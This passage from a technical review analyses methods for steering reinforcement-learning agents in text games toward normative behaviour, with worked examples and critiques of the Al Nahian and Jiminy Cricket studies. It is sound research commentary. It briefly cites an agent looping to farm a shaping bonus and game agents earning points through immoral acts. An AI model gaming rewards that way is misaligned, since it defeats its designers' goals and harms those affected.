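GG-pos multiplies the task reward, R_env, by L_norm. If stamping a form earns a task reward of 1, and L_norm is 1.5 for one way of doing it and 0.5 for another, the agent receives 1.5 or 0.5 and learns to prefer the first. Because GG-pos doesn't use L_non, it can reward an action that the classifier labels non-normative or punish one labeled normative. For example, when L_norm is −1 and L_non is −3, the classifier is 88% confident that the action is normative, but GG-pos turns a task reward of 1 into −1.

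GG-mix uses both logits:

R = R_env × (L_norm − L_non)

If the two scores are equal, they cancel and the agent receives no reward. If the non-normative score is higher, the task reward becomes a penalty, as the researchers intended. The table applies the formula to a post-office clerk, using invented numbers.

| Act | Task reward | d | GG-mix reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp a form politely | 1 | +2 | +2 |
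| Stamp a form rudely | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Help a customer | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Insult a customer | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Help a customer, losing a point | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Insult a customer, losing a point | −1 | −2 | +2 |

The first two rows show the desired result. In the next two, kind and cruel actions earn the same reward because neither advances the task. This also holds for GG-pos, and a better classifier wouldn't help, because zero times any score is zero. In the last two rows, the agent earns more by insulting the customer, and the error grows with the classifier's confidence. This happens only in environments that give negative task rewards.

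With GG-pos and GG-mix, an act of help that earns no task reward earns no normative reward either, however large the classifier's score. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that these agents rarely helped customers in their post-office world because the added normative reward didn't make up for the lost task reward, but the formulas don't add a separate normative reward to the task reward.

A related problem arises in the many games that reward the agent only for reaching a goal. In the earlier pharmacy example, the only reward was 10 for arriving home, worth about 5.9 at the start of the thief's route and 5.3 at the start of the buyer's. The agent earns that reward by walking through the front door, so only the classifier's score for that step affects the total. If that score is 1.5 on both routes, the totals become 8.9 and 8.0, and the agent still steals.

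Under GG-mix, the score for walking home might also be negative, so an agent that earns its reward by walking somewhere could be penalized for the move that gets it there. The researchers' classifier gave "go south" a normative score of 0.28 and a non-normative score of 0.37, averaged over the crowd's phrasings, and the other three compass directions also leaned slightly non-normative.

GG-pos and GG-mix can therefore only steer the agent between ways of earning a task reward. That is enough when a game rewards both a gentle route and a violent one, as the researchers' bank-robbery game did, but not when being considerate is separate from the task.

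### Adding to the reward

The obvious repair is to add the two signals:

R = R_env + λd

Helping a customer now earns 2λ when d is 2, even if the task reward is zero. The designer has to choose λ, which converts the classifier's scores into units of task reward. Suppose an agent working as a clerk can stamp ten forms for 1 point each in a 50-step episode. If λ is 1, the agent can earn 100 points by spending every step on small courtesies with d = 2, so it has no reason to stamp anything. If λ is 0.01, each courtesy earns 0.02 points, which is too little for the agent to give up stamping a form.

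Al Nahian and colleagues also tried adding the classifier's output to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises, as Peng and colleagues had done with a language model in 2020. These agents generally struggled to settle on a policy.

Researchers who write norms explicitly have had the same tuning problem. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes *normative restraining bolts*, which attach penalties to norm violations. Designers must find suitable penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changes. The article presents a newer version that treats each norm as a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from several rewards at once. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues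 instead design the environment so that an agent pursuing its own objective will learn behaviour aligned with several moral values. Both approaches replace some of the guesswork with theory, but they need norms or values in a form the theory can use, and a classifier's scores for single sentences aren't yet in that form.

### Multiplying the actor's logits

GG-shaped leaves the reward alone. At each step the classifier scores an elaboration of every available command, and the program multiplies each of the actor's logits by the corresponding difference:

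L′ₐ = Lₐ × (L_norm − L_non)

Softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities, and the agent samples its command from them. The task reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a kind act can become more likely even if it earns no reward.

Suppose the clerk can help a customer or interrupt one, and the actor gives both a logit of +1. If d is +2 for helping and −2 for interrupting, the new logits are 2 and −2, and the agent helps with probability 0.98. If the actor instead gives both a logit of −1, the new logits are −2 and 2, and the agent interrupts with probability 0.98.

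Logits of +1 and +1 describe the same policy as −1 and −1, an even chance of each action, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax. But under GG-shaped, adding a constant c to every actor logit multiplies the odds of helping over interrupting by exp(c(d_help − d_interrupt)), which is e⁴ᶜ here. A constant that has no effect on the actor's own behaviour therefore determines whether the classifier pushes the agent toward helping or interrupting.

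The formula can even favour an action that both the actor and the classifier score lower. If the actor's logits are −0.5 for helping and −2 for interrupting, the actor alone would interrupt 18% of the time. Multiplying these logits by the classifier's differences of +2 and −2 gives −1 and 4, so the agent interrupts 99% of the time, when the classifier should have made interrupting less likely.

Multiplying the logits by d also distorts the choice between neutral actions, which make up most of what an agent does. An actor that has learned to go east might give "go east" a logit of 3 and "go west" a logit of −3, so it goes east more than 99% of the time. If d is 0 for both commands, both products are 0 and the agent chooses each command half the time. If d is −0.5 for both, it goes west 95% of the time.

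The 2021 paper describes no step that would prevent this, such as shifting the actor's logits so that they are all positive, though the researchers' program may have included one. GG-shaped helped customers more often than the other agents did in the post-office world, so the reversal evidently didn't dominate there.

Training might also correct the problem if π in the update formula means the probability after the multiplication rather than before it, which the paper doesn't specify. In that case, the actor can learn to compensate. When an action has a negative d, training raises its probability by lowering its logit, so a useful command that the classifier scores badly ends up with a negative logit. But the actor can cancel good advice in the same way. If the differences are fixed and none is zero, the actor can produce any policy with the right logits, and the reward still favours the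 policy that does best at the task. The random choice among three elaborations makes compensating harder, because the actor can't predict which difference will apply.

If π means the probability before the multiplication, a poor result can make a bad action more attractive. When interrupting earns less than the critic predicted, training lowers its logit. Once the logit drops below zero, multiplying it by the negative difference gives a positive score, and the agent may interrupt more.

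Scaling the classifier's output in GG-shaped changes how consistently the agent chooses its top-ranked command but leaves the ranking unchanged. It therefore doesn't adjust how strongly the agent favours normative actions, although Al Nahian and colleagues write that it does. Doubling every difference doubles every product, so if interrupting ranked first, the agent interrupts even more. Shrinking the differences toward zero brings all the products toward zero, so the agent chooses at random instead of returning to the actor's own policy.

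### Multiplying probabilities

The original policy shaping avoids these faults because it multiplies probabilities, which are never negative. Griffith and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from a person who watches it and sometimes labels an action "right" or "wrong". They assume that the person knows the best action but that each label the agent receives is correct only with probability C, called the *consistency*. If Δₐ is the number of "right" labels for action a minus the number of "wrong" ones, and each state has a single best action, the feedback gives action a a weight of

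C^(Δₐ) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent rescales these weights into a feedback policy π_F and multiplies it by π_R, the policy it has learned from reward:

π ∝ π_R × π_F

Suppose C is 0.8, and a trainer has labelled helping "right" twice and interrupting "wrong" once. Helping gets a weight of 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2, and interrupting gets 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05, so the feedback favours helping by 64 to 1. An agent that would have interrupted 90% of the time now helps about 88% of the time. If C were 0.5, the labels would be random and the two weights would be equal.

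Since multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, the rule is an addition in terms of logits:

L′ₐ = Lₐ + Δₐ × ln(C / (1 − C))

The same form works for a classifier if its score replaces the trainer's labels:

L′ₐ = Lₐ + k·dₐ

k sets the strength of the advice. With k at 1, if the actor's logits start at 1 and 1, the clerk's logits become 3 and −1. If they start at −1 and −1, they become 1 and −3. In both cases, the probability of helping is 0.98. An action with a difference of 0 keeps its logit, so the agent can still navigate. Setting k to 0 restores the actor's own policy.

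Griffith and colleagues tested their method, Advise, with a simulated trainer in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 matches the same learner without feedback, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when it received perfect feedback after every action. Converting the same feedback into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer commented on only half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored 0.22 in Frogger, compared with 0.05 for converting feedback into rewards. In Pac-Man, the scores were 0.13 for Advise and 0.17 for rewards, too close to show which method was better.

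The reward version also needed tuning for each game. The researchers tried several values for a "right" label, and the best was 100 in Pac-Man but 1 in Frogger. They needed this tuning even with tiny games and a perfect trainer, which is good evidence for keeping advice and reward separate.

Two of Griffith and colleagues' assumptions don't hold for norms. The first is that the trainer's feedback and the reward are both evidence about which action is best for the task. Multiplying is the right way to combine independent evidence about one question, but a classifier trained on stories provides evidence about which action people would approve of. The product is then a compromise between two aims, and k expresses how much task performance the designer is willing to give up. The second assumption is that the trainer's errors are random, so more labels would eventually correct them, but a classifier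 that misjudges a sentence will misjudge it in the same way on every visit.

Addition doesn't remove the problem of scale either. As an actor becomes more certain, the gaps between its logits grow. If its logit for interrupting is 10 higher than its logit for helping, and the classifier favours helping by 4, the agent still interrupts more than 99% of the time. If the advice is applied during training, the actor can also learn to subtract it. One solution is to apply the advice only after training, when the actor can no longer adapt. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* does this in full-length text games, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues) does it to make agents fairer.

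### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

*Potential-based shaping*, the cautious kind of reward shaping, adds bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that these bonuses don't change which policies are optimal. This guarantee is useful because badly chosen bonuses can distract an agent from its goal. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a target rode in a loop to keep collecting a bonus.

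Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states. With Φ at 0 in the last one, nothing the agent does can change this total.

This makes the method useless for forbidding anything. Suppose a designer tries to deter the pharmacy thief by setting Φ to −3 whenever the agent is holding stolen medicine and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.9. If the thief takes the medicine on the third of six actions, the reward for that step falls by 2.7. But the next two steps each add 0.3, and the last adds 3 because arriving home ends the episode and resets Φ to 0. After discounting, these additions exactly cancel the penalty, so stealing earns as much total reward as before.

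A norm signal has to overcome the thief's lead of 0.59 to make buying the best policy. A one-time bonus for buying on the fourth action must exceed 0.81, while a fine for stealing on the third action must exceed 0.73. A designer can't work out either figure without knowing how much the shortcut is worth.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus that isn't potential-based will change the best policy in some environment (Brown University course slides, 2024). It may not do so in a particular task. A bonus of 0.5 for buying medicine isn't potential-based, yet the agent here would still steal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theory to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A normative reward must fall outside that set to change which policies are best.

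Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, so GG-pos has an effect only when L_norm differs between the actions that earn task reward. If the classifier gives all of them 1.5, the agent behaves as it would have without the stories.

Potential-based bonuses can still speed up learning, and Ng and colleagues give methods for building them from subgoals. The events in Quixote's trajectory tree could serve as subgoals, but bonuses built this way wouldn't stop the agent from stealing.

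### What the classifier has to get right

The designs don't all depend on the classifier in the same way.

| Design | Commands scored at each step | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GG-pos | The chosen one | The sign and size of L_norm on its own |
| GG-mix | The chosen one | The sign of d, and its size compared with other rewarded actions |
| GG-shaped | Every available one | The sign and size of d, and the actor's logits must be positive |
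| Adding d to the reward | The chosen one | The sign and size of d, converted into task reward |
| Adding d to the logits | Every available one | The gaps in d between the available commands |

The sign of d is unreliable because classifiers often misplace the boundary between good and bad on unfamiliar material, as XLNet did on *Plotto*. Suppose the actor gives a useful command a logit of 3 and a useless one a logit of 1, and both commands are harmless. If the classifier gives both a difference of +1, GG-shaped picks the useful command 88% of the time. If the classifier's boundary is off by 2, so that both get −1, the figure falls to 12%. Adding the differences to the logits gives 88% in both cases, because an equal error on every command cancels out.

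An additive rule can therefore work with a classifier that only ranks actions correctly, but the scores still need to be a sensible size. A difference of 2 ought to mean that the classifier is right 88% of the time, but the comic-trained BERT was right 74% of the time on *Plotto* and 65% on science fiction. Those accuracies justify differences of only about 1.0 and 0.6. A network whose scores are larger than its accuracy warrants is poorly *calibrated*. The designer can correct for this by lowering k, if there are labelled examples from the new task to measure the accuracy on.

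The rule scores every available command, so with ten commands and an error rate of one in four, two or three scores will typically be wrong at any step. The rule then raises the probability of whichever commands the classifier has overrated. It also requires the classifier to keep running for as long as the agent acts. GG-pos and GG-mix need the classifier only during training, after which its influence, including the effect of its mistakes, is fixed in the actor's weights.

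## What the steered agents did in three small text worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues built three text games to compare GG-pos, GG-mix and GG-shaped with a baseline agent that learned from task reward alone. In each game, at least one steered agent behaved more normatively than the baseline by the researchers' measure. It is much less clear that the comic strip was responsible, because the classifier's scores for individual commands barely separate kind acts from unkind ones, and an agent can score as well behaved on the measure when it is only wasting time.

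### Three games and what good behaviour costs in each

In Playground World, the agent can finish its quest without any normative actions, but it has time to take some along the way. The only drawback of good behaviour is the extra steps. The commands for helping, annoying or interrupting teammates and for joining or avoiding a meeting seem to belong to this world.

In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery and can do so by normative or non-normative means. The non-normative route is shorter, which gives the agent an incentive to take it, much as in the pharmacy. For example, the agent can ask an informant for help or beat the informant, and it can call the police or shoot the robbers.

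Clerk World is the post office mentioned earlier. Ten forms lie around the building, and the agent earns a small reward for each one it finds and stamps. It earns a larger reward for completing the main task, which requires only some of the forms. It can also "aid" or "ask" the customers and a coworker, but each time it does, the game cancels the reward for one form chosen at random. The agent can still stamp that form but earns no reward for doing so.

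This rule is meant to represent working time lost to helping. It arguably penalizes the agent twice, because each act of help also uses up one of the 50 actions in an episode. Clerk World has no obviously wrong actions, so it tests only whether the agent will help others to its own disadvantage.

| World | Task | Cost of normative behaviour | Training episodes | Most actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
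| Playground | Complete a quest | Extra steps | 4,000 | 100 |
| Superhero | Stop a bank robbery | A longer route | 2,500 | 100 |
| Clerk | Find and stamp forms | The reward for one form per act | 1,000 | 50 |

The researchers trained each agent five times in each world and averaged the results. Fifty crowd workers wrote the action elaborations.

The agents took at most 50,000 actions during training in Clerk World, compared with 250,000 in Superhero World and 400,000 in Playground World. The researchers chose longer training for the other two worlds because agents took longer to settle on a policy there, yet describe Clerk World as the more challenging environment.

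### What the agents did

In Playground World, all four agents learned to earn the maximum task reward. The baseline learned that normative actions were unnecessary, while GG-pos and GG-shaped ended up choosing normative actions about 40% of the time.

All four agents also earned the maximum in Superhero World, but they took different routes. The baseline found the shorter route and came to prefer it. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the normative route, and GG-shaped took it more often than not.

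In Clerk World, the baseline earned the most task reward and learned not to help anyone. GG-pos and GG-mix rarely helped anyone either. GG-shaped helped significantly more than the others, but earned about 40% of the best task score the researchers observed. They conclude that GG-shaped handles complicated trade-offs best, and describe it as two to six times more normative throughout training.

### How the classifier scored the commands

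The researchers published the classifier's average "normative" and "non-normative" scores for all 36 commands in the three games. A command's two scores don't add up to 1 the way probabilities would, so they are useful mainly for comparing commands. Helping teammates scored 0.363 for "normative" and 0.200 for "non-normative", and annoying them scored almost the same, at 0.345 and 0.218.

The table pairs more considerate commands with less considerate ones. Each number is the classifier's normative score for a command minus its non-normative score, so a higher number means a more normative rating.

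| More considerate | Difference | Less considerate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | +0.163 | Annoy teammates | +0.127 |
| Share ideas | +0.107 | Make fun of others | +0.122 |
| Join meeting | +0.090 | Avoid meeting | +0.148 |
| Ask informant | +0.039 | Beat informant | −0.024 |
| Prompt surrender | +0.015 | Shoot robbers | +0.035 |
| Give money | +0.081 | Take money | +0.155 |

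The classifier put only two of the six pairs in the right order. Some pairs are debatable. For example, taking money might mean recovering it from the robbers. But the classifier also scored making fun of people higher than sharing ideas with them, which is hard to justify.

More strangely, all four compass directions leaned non-normative on average. The only other command that did was beating the informant. Going north scored 0.274 for "normative" and 0.310 for "non-normative", so it leaned non-normative slightly more than the beating did, and going south leaned that way more than any other command. A description of going north had the highest non-normative score of any sentence in the three games, 0.471, while no description of shooting the robbers scored above 0.310.

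One reason is that the comic has no label for acts that are neither good nor bad, so the classifier had to label walking as one or the other. In their 2025 corpus paper, Al Nahian and colleagues call the two-way label a coarse representation of values that may be difficult to use for alignment. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* by steering agents with Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of moral judgement. Delphi can label an action positive, neutral or negative.

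The crowd workers' sentences may also be partly responsible. The researchers had expected emotionally charged words in descriptions of acts such as shooting the robbers, but the classifier registered few extremes there. The workers did use some charged words when describing vaguer commands such as "go", "wait" and "look". Describing the shooting as stopping dangerous criminals, for example, would have made it sound fairly respectable, and writing that the agent stormed off to the north would have made an ordinary walk sound angry.

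### How weak scores could still change behaviour

The steered agents behaved differently from the baseline, so the scores must have had some effect. The published scores suggest a different explanation for each world, though they are only a rough guide to the classifier's raw logits, which the agents used.

In Superhero World, a few correct scores may have been enough to steer the agent. If the game rewards the agent for getting information, GG-mix would turn that reward into a penalty if the agent beat the informant, but not if it asked. Calling the police has a difference of +0.109, three times that of shooting the robbers, so the same task reward would produce three times as much reward under GG-mix. The classifier rated capturing the robbers and shooting them the same, but an agent that had already called the police might never have to choose between them.

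GG-pos uses only the normative score, which is 0.370 for calling the police and 0.324 for shooting. The first is only 14% higher, but that is enough to make up for as many as 13 extra steps if the discount factor is 0.99. Reinforcement learning gradually shifts the agent toward whichever route brings more reward, even if the difference is small, which would explain why GG-pos and GG-mix took the normative route almost every time. It would have amplified a small preference for the violent route in the same way.

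The scores suggest that GG-shaped may have helped people in Clerk World because it struggled to act on what it had learned. The classifier did not particularly favor helping, since it gave "aid" a difference of +0.110 and "ask" +0.096, but "wait" +0.133 and "drop" +0.114. Differences this small bring all of GG-shaped's logits close to zero, which makes its choice of action more random.

Suppose the actor has learned to stamp forms and gives "stamp" a logit of 3 and "aid" a logit of −3. Without steering, it would choose "aid" about 0.2% of the time. If the raw differences are as small as the published ones, steering changes the logits to 0.27 and −0.33, and the agent chooses "aid" 35% of the time. It would look far more helpful than the baseline and earn far less, as GG-shaped did, even though the classifier scored the two commands almost equally. The negative scores for movement would lower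 its earnings further, because an agent that has trouble moving finds fewer forms.

The actor could learn to compensate by producing larger logits, but that takes practice, and the agents had the least practice in Clerk World. GG-shaped reached the maximum task reward in the other two worlds, where it could take at least five times as many actions. Those worlds also didn't penalize unnecessary actions, so practice alone may not explain its success there. The researchers also note that task reward in Clerk World fell later in training without a matching rise in normative actions, so something other than helping must have caused at least that part of the loss.

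Playground World is the most puzzling case. About 40% of GG-pos's actions there counted as normative, even though it earned nothing for actions that brought no task reward, including helping a teammate. The multiplier changed with the randomly chosen elaboration, which made the rewards noisier, so the agent may never have settled on the shortest route. It had up to 100 actions per episode, so it could waste many of them and still collect the full reward. These wasted actions might explain the 40%, depending on what the researchers counted.

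### What the measure counts as normative

Al Nahian and colleagues couldn't compare the agents by total reward, because each design calculates reward differently. They used a ratio instead:

share of normative actions = n_norm / (n_norm + n_task)

Here n_task is the number of task-oriented actions the agent takes, and n_norm is the number of normative ones. In Playground World, the task-oriented actions are those on the shortest path to the end of the main quest. In Clerk World, the task-oriented actions are moving, taking and stamping. The normative actions are all the other available actions, except any that make the main quest fail.

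If the researchers applied this definition literally, annoying teammates counts as normative as long as it doesn't ruin the quest. Making fun of others, looking around, waiting and taking a wrong turn also count. An agent that takes six steps along the shortest path and stops four times to look around would score 40%, the same as GG-pos and GG-shaped in Playground World.

The researchers may have labelled actions more strictly in practice. They report labelling "a subset" of the actions and discuss the Clerk World results in terms of altruistic acts, which suggests that they counted "aid" and "ask" but not idle commands. If so, GG-shaped did help people more often, though the classifier may not have been the reason. The Playground result is harder to defend, because the description doesn't distinguish kind acts there from pointless ones.

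The ratio also has no ideal value. An agent that never does its task scores 100%, although doing one's job is itself a social norm. An employer who hired a clerk to stamp forms would probably object if the clerk chatted to customers all day. GG-shaped's lost task reward might therefore count against it even on purely normative grounds. Separate counts of, for example, customers helped and forms stamped would have been more informative.

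Most of these problems don't apply to Superhero World because it uses a different ratio, which compares normative actions with non-normative ones. A high score means the agent chose the gentler of two routes that both stop the robbery. Of the three results, this is the best evidence that a classifier trained on a children's comic can influence behaviour in a situation the comic never showed.

Al Nahian and colleagues describe the resulting policies as "perceived as being more normative", but they didn't ask people what they thought of the agents in any of the three experiments. In the tests of Quixote and Story Shaping, people judged the agents from replays or transcripts, whereas here the crowd workers only described the commands. The researchers argue that their own labels generally agree with the crowd workers, since agents steered by most of the workers' sentences preferred the actions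 labelled normative. That is indirect evidence at best, because the workers never said which actions they approved of.

Such labels can disagree with people's opinions. Ammanabrolu and colleagues worked with a later set of games in which trained annotators had marked good and bad actions in the program code. They showed crowd workers 210 of the marked situations, each with the 15 preceding turns of play, and collected five opinions on each. The workers considered 81% of the situations morally relevant, and they agreed with the annotators about whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time. When the labels also specified who was affected and how seriously, exact agreement fell to 24%, so Ammanabrolu and colleagues used only the distinction between good and bad. Labels given to actions only because they are off the shortest path could easily match people's opinions less often, since these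 annotators were at least trying to judge morality.

### One set of wordings in three

Al Nahian and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the elaborations mattered. They trained GG-mix agents on one of the three sets of sentences at a time, instead of mixing them, and kept everything else the same.

In Superhero World, agents trained on two of the three sets of command descriptions strongly preferred normative actions. The agent trained on the third set mixed normative and non-normative actions, because the classifier had given some of the sentences the opposite label from the researchers' own. Describing the same commands differently was therefore enough to change how the agent dealt with a robbery. Three sets are too few to show how often this would happen.

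The same errors explain why GG-shaped was less consistent in Superhero World than the two designs that change the reward. Suppose that the differences for three descriptions of calling the police are +1, +1 and −1. Over many episodes, GG-mix averages a third of the task reward for that command, which is still positive, so it learns to call the police. GG-shaped uses whichever sentence the program has just drawn. One time in three, that sentence is the one scored −1, which reverses the sign of the actor's logit when the agent chooses. The researchers saw this effect, with the same action ranking high on some occasions and low on others.

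Averaging the scores of all three sentences before steering would reduce the problem. If the classifier were wrong about 25% of sentences and its errors were independent, a majority vote over three sentences would be wrong about 16% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because three descriptions of the same act are likely to share whatever misleads the classifier.

Using outside writers makes the test fairer, but the agent still depends just as much on how its actions are described. The researchers acknowledge that a writer can make a normative act look non-normative, or the reverse. Anyone who used such an agent would have to describe its actions, and would partly decide its norms in the process.

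### The missing control

Comparing the steered agents with the baseline doesn't isolate the classifier's contribution, because the baseline lacks both the classifier and the multiplication of rewards or logits. A better comparison would be an agent that uses the same formula with meaningless scores, for example by shuffling the classifier's scores among the available commands at every step. If GG-shaped still helped customers with shuffled scores, what the classifier learned from the comic could not explain that behavior.

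Research on language models shows why this matters. Developers often train these models on maths problems by rewarding correct answers. Some researchers have instead tried a *random reward*, which *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defines as 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard maths test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random version, the researchers would have credited all 29.1 points to the information in the rewards. Models from two other families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about what causes the effect.

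A stricter method is the *yoked control*, in which two learners receive the same rewards but only one learner's actions affect them. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), one copy of a language model received rewards that depended on its answers, while its twin received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. A yoked control for GG-mix would give a second agent the first one's sequence of classifier scores, regardless of its own actions. That agent would receive the same noise without the guidance. This control is still imperfect because the twins soon act differently and so practise different things, which is why the paper included a second experiment.

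An agent that has learned nothing is a useful baseline. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested one on a set of commercial text adventures. By their measure of harm to others, an agent with a random, untrained network scored 2.75 per episode, and an agent trained only on game score did worse, at 3.13. But the untrained agent completed only 0.88% of the games, compared with 3.68% for the trained one, so it did far more harm for each point of progress. A similar baseline in Clerk World would show how often an agent helps people when it picks commands at random.

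The Superhero result needs a different control. The average scores in that world stay the same from run to run, so they push every agent toward the same route. Even meaningless fixed scores would do this, and some sets would favour the gentle route by luck. All five training runs used the same classifier and sentences, so their agreement shows only that training is stable. To find out whether the classifier would usually pick the right route, researchers would have to test it on many different robberies or compare it with many sets of random fixed scores.

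Neither control would take much computing power, since the researchers trained each agent on a single consumer graphics card. They said they would release their code, models and games on full publication, which came in a journal in 2024.

### Later use of the three worlds

Later researchers used other games instead of repeating these experiments. Ammanabrolu and colleagues describe the 2021 study as one of the two closest in spirit to their own, but they tested their agent on the text adventures that Hendrycks and colleagues had annotated. Sagar's *Patronus* also used five of those games. The findings from Playground, Superhero and Clerk World therefore still appear to be based only on the original runs.

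Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the three worlds as too small, with 12 locations in total and no objects to interact with, compared with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects in their own games. The point about objects isn't quite right, because the clerk picks up forms and stamps them. The point about size is fair, since an agent keeps meeting the same few choices and one lucky score can decide the result. But the small worlds have an advantage, because their designers set exactly how many points an agent gives up by behaving well. Nobody has fixed that number in advance for helping a stranger in a commercial adventure game.

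## Steering agents through full-length text games

In the three small worlds, the game lists every command the agent can give. A full-length text adventure accepts whatever the player types, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues estimate that *Zork I*, a game of average difficulty, allows about 10¹⁴ commands at each step. No classifier can score them all, so another model must first shortlist some. Researchers can therefore keep harmful commands off the shortlist, in addition to intervening in the reward or the choice of action.

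Long games also reward bad conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues examined expert solutions to 25 such games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by their labels. In one scene, the player earns points for killing a lizard gruesomely. In others, the player earns no points for helping an old man and loses none for blowing pepper in a butler's face. An agent that pursues a high score therefore faces the pharmacy problem repeatedly, in situations that researchers did not design to test it.

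### How Jiminy Cricket measures harm

Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, contains 25 games from Infocom, the leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s, whose source code had recently resurfaced. A team of graduate and undergraduate students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code, marking every place where the player does something morally relevant. With these annotations, researchers can detect harm from any action an agent takes, including actions nobody expected.

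Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The labels are *pro tanto*, meaning that a bad act has something bad about it even if the circumstances might justify it. The students marked an act if it was relevant under at least one of five traditions (law, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and ordinary morality). This standard is broader than what Al Nahian and colleagues call "normative", since a utilitarian objection is enough to mark an act that most people would accept.

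Agents of the time got stuck almost immediately, so Hendrycks and colleagues started them at five places along an expert's route through each game. This more than tripled the number of different labelled situations the baseline agent encountered. Each episode lasted at most 100 actions. The main harm score adds up the seriousness of all bad acts toward others in an episode, and completion is the share of the points remaining at the start that the agent earns.

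### Penalising flagged actions

In the baseline, CALM, a small language model (GPT-2) trained on records of people playing other text games proposes plausible commands for the current scene. A Q-learning network then learns which commands lead to points.

To this agent Hendrycks and colleagues added what they call an artificial conscience, or more formally Commonsense Morality Policy Shaping (CMPS). A morality classifier gives each proposed command a in context c a score f(a), and the program subtracts a penalty from the command's Q-value if the score is above a threshold τ:

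Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. γ is the size of the penalty, not the discount factor, and the researchers set it to 10, which is large enough to amount to a ban. Suppose taking money from a stranger's kitchen has a Q-value of 4 and leaving has a Q-value of 1. If the classifier flags only the theft, the values become −6 and 1, and with softmax the agent steals less than 0.1% of the time. If it flags both, the values become −6 and −9, and the agent steals 95% of the time, the same as it would with no penalty.

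Subtraction avoids the sign reversals that occur with GG-shaped. It should also be harder for the agent to undo, because a Q-value estimates future points and should not rise to offset a penalty applied only when the agent chooses. The rule isn't specific to morality. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) used policy shaping in the same games with a personality classifier, for example to make an agent high in openness, and set the weight to 2.

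The classifier is a RoBERTa model trained on short descriptions of everyday situations from the ETHICS dataset. Its only input is the command, turned into a sentence such as "I take money," which doesn't show whose money it is. The classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions.

| Agent | Harm to others per episode | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, no conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
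| CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CMPS without a threshold | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| CMPS with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward shaping with the true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

CMPS reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The 39% comes from the paper's tables; its text states 64%.) The agent also did less harm at every stage of training, which matters for the old objection that an agent may hurt someone while it is still learning. The researchers also found that simply stopping CALM earlier did not do as well, even though harm builds up steadily over an episode while progress slows down.

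The reduction in harm varies widely between games. In the published table, CMPS did less harm than CALM in 22 of the 25 games, but *Starcross* and *Moonmist* alone account for about half of the total reduction. Without those two, the reduction is about 26%. CALM did more harm in *Starcross* than in any other game and scored slightly below zero there, so much of the harm the conscience removed was violence that earned the agent no points.

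Even steering with the true labels, which removed nearly all harm, lowered completion only from 3.68% to 3.52%. But the expert who finishes the games does 14.12 points of harm per episode, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that these routes contain few unnecessary immoral acts, so some puzzles apparently can't be solved without causing harm. An agent that collects under 4% of the available points seldom reaches such puzzles, which helps explain the small drop in completion. The result therefore doesn't show that a more capable agent could finish these games without harming anyone.

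The variants in the table test two choices that the small worlds left open. One is whether to use the classifier's raw score or only a yes or no. The raw score did worse on both measures, even though evidence from moral-foundation classifiers had suggested that rankings carry over to new material better than yes-or-no answers do. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise. With a penalty of 10, a harmless command that scores 0.3 loses 3 points of Q-value, while one that scores 0.1 loses only 1, so random variation in the scores could determine which one the agent chooses. A threshold ignores such differences among harmless commands, which make up most of the commands.

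The other choice is between shaping the reward and shaping the policy. With the classifier's labels, the two gave fairly similar results. With true labels, agents with policy shaping did a tenth as much harm as agents with reward shaping. Reward shaping subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral act, so a theft that gained several points still increased the agent's total reward. The agent also has to commit an act before it can learn that the act is penalized. Hendrycks and colleagues see one advantage in reward shaping, because it applies the penalty after the act, when the consequences are known.

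Another classifier, which estimates how pleasant a situation is for the people in it, let through more harm overall (2.44) than CMPS but less of the most serious kind (0.040 per episode against 0.054).

### Filtering actions before learning

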